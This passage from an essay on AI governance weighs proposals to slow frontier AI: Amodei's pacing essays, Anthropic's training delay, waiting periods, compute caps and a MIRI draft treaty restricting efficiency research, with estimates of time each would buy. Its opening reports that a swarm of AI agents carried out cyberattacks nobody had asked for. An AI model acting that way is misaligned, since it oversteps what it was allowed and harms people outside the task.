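If the controls can't catch up, AI companies could slow down. In September, Dario Amodei called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Two things had changed his mind about the need to slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for.

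He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used the time well.

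His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turns this into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host embedded evaluators. The government could block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. To slow AI's improvement of AI, companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to develop its successors. Amodei still considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

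Anthropic also acted on its own, delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making AI behave as people intend). According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei calls the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI.

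The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, has estimated how much time such measures would gain. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate of only two to three days gained from the six-week delay, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The delay applies to one training run, while research continues. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of a stricter measure, a limit on the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable.

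| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | about 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| The same | about 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| The same | 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
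| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research from January 2027 | about a year | Rapid, AI-driven acceleration |

A 60-day wait can cause a delay of more than 60 days because it applies again to each new AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get a similar result for superintelligence, and a 37-day delay for the 14-day wait. But they used the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement doesn't show that the model is right.

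Amodei and Lifland can both be correct about the six-week delay, because it may erase much of Anthropic's lead over competitors while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. If a hardware control takes five and a half years to deploy, two or three days is about 0.1% of that time.

Even a year's delay would help only if efficiency research slowed too. If companies postponed their largest training runs but kept finding cheaper methods, a fixed threshold would become outdated as quickly as before. A cap on research compute is more promising because it could also slow the search for those methods. Chip sales would also continue during a slowdown, so each year without controls on new chips would add to the stock of uncontrolled ones.

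Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. They are responding to the usual objection that China would catch up. In Gan's model, likewise, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because 81 percent of the country's progress at the start comes from the leader's work. Gan fitted that share to a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the figure isn't independent evidence.

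Even on those figures, a halt by one country is safe for only about a year. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and so require an agreement with China. Amodei's approach is to slow down while keeping China short of chips. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and a third bill on chip exports.

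A slowdown also needs some of the controls it is supposed to make time for. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any limit on AI research requires audited reports of how companies use their compute. Without them, a company could promise to wait 60 days and meanwhile use the new model on unmonitored chips. Auditors could start with company records, so the audits needn't wait for new chips.

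### Restricting research on efficiency

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would go much further. They drafted a treaty, led by the United States and China, that could halt progress toward superintelligence for decades. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility.

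Scher and colleagues think these limits would fail without restrictions on research. If training requirements keep falling threefold a year, the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored has to shrink at the same rate to remain equally safe. A limit of 16 chips would fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Eventually inspectors would have to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if possible.

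Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training 7.2-fold, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute than today's methods and make the limits useless with little warning.

The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on methods for training outside monitored facilities. Work on applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery would remain legal. A technical body would decide which restricted projects could continue under supervision, and could change the definitions and compute thresholds.

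The potential gain is larger than from any other remedy here. Scher's informal guess is that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because the most productive ideas might continue. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. If the same square-root rule applied to all research effort, then:

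*at 10 percent of the effort: pace = √0.1 ≈ 32 percent, so a tenfold margin lasts 6.6 years*

*at 1 percent of the effort: pace = √0.01 = 10 percent, so a tenfold margin lasts 21 years*

Without a ban, the same margin lasts 2.1 years. Both inputs are guesses, but even 2.1 years would give most hardware controls time to arrive.

Enforcing the ban would be very hard. Scher cites a study of two leading models, which found that developing about half of the innovations behind them had taken less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small. He lists 28 ways to verify a ban and considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most promising against secret projects.

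Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting secret research when someone tried to use a discovery. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers on a secret project would eventually want a big cluster to test theirs. Inspectors who reviewed the code of every large training run could look for undeclared methods. A state with a hidden data centre could avoid that review.

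The draft also relies on the small number of people who can do this work, probably thousands or tens of thousands. This argument was stronger in 2025, when Scher and colleagues thought existing AI didn't obviously contribute much to frontier research. METR now believes that help from AI caused much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. A secret project with a stolen model might need few human researchers, so inspectors would have to monitor the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

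Many people will object to the ban even if it works. Governments could use it to suppress legitimate science or watch political opponents, and Scher and colleagues list both risks. They reply that superintelligence built by a private company could give a handful of people far more power than this treaty would give any government. But the surveillance would begin immediately, and their reply is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence soon.

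They also point to American law on nuclear weapons, which treats design information as secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, creates it. The law's constitutionality remains unsettled. In 1979, the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on AI research would affect far more people, and much of the knowledge it would try to contain is already public.
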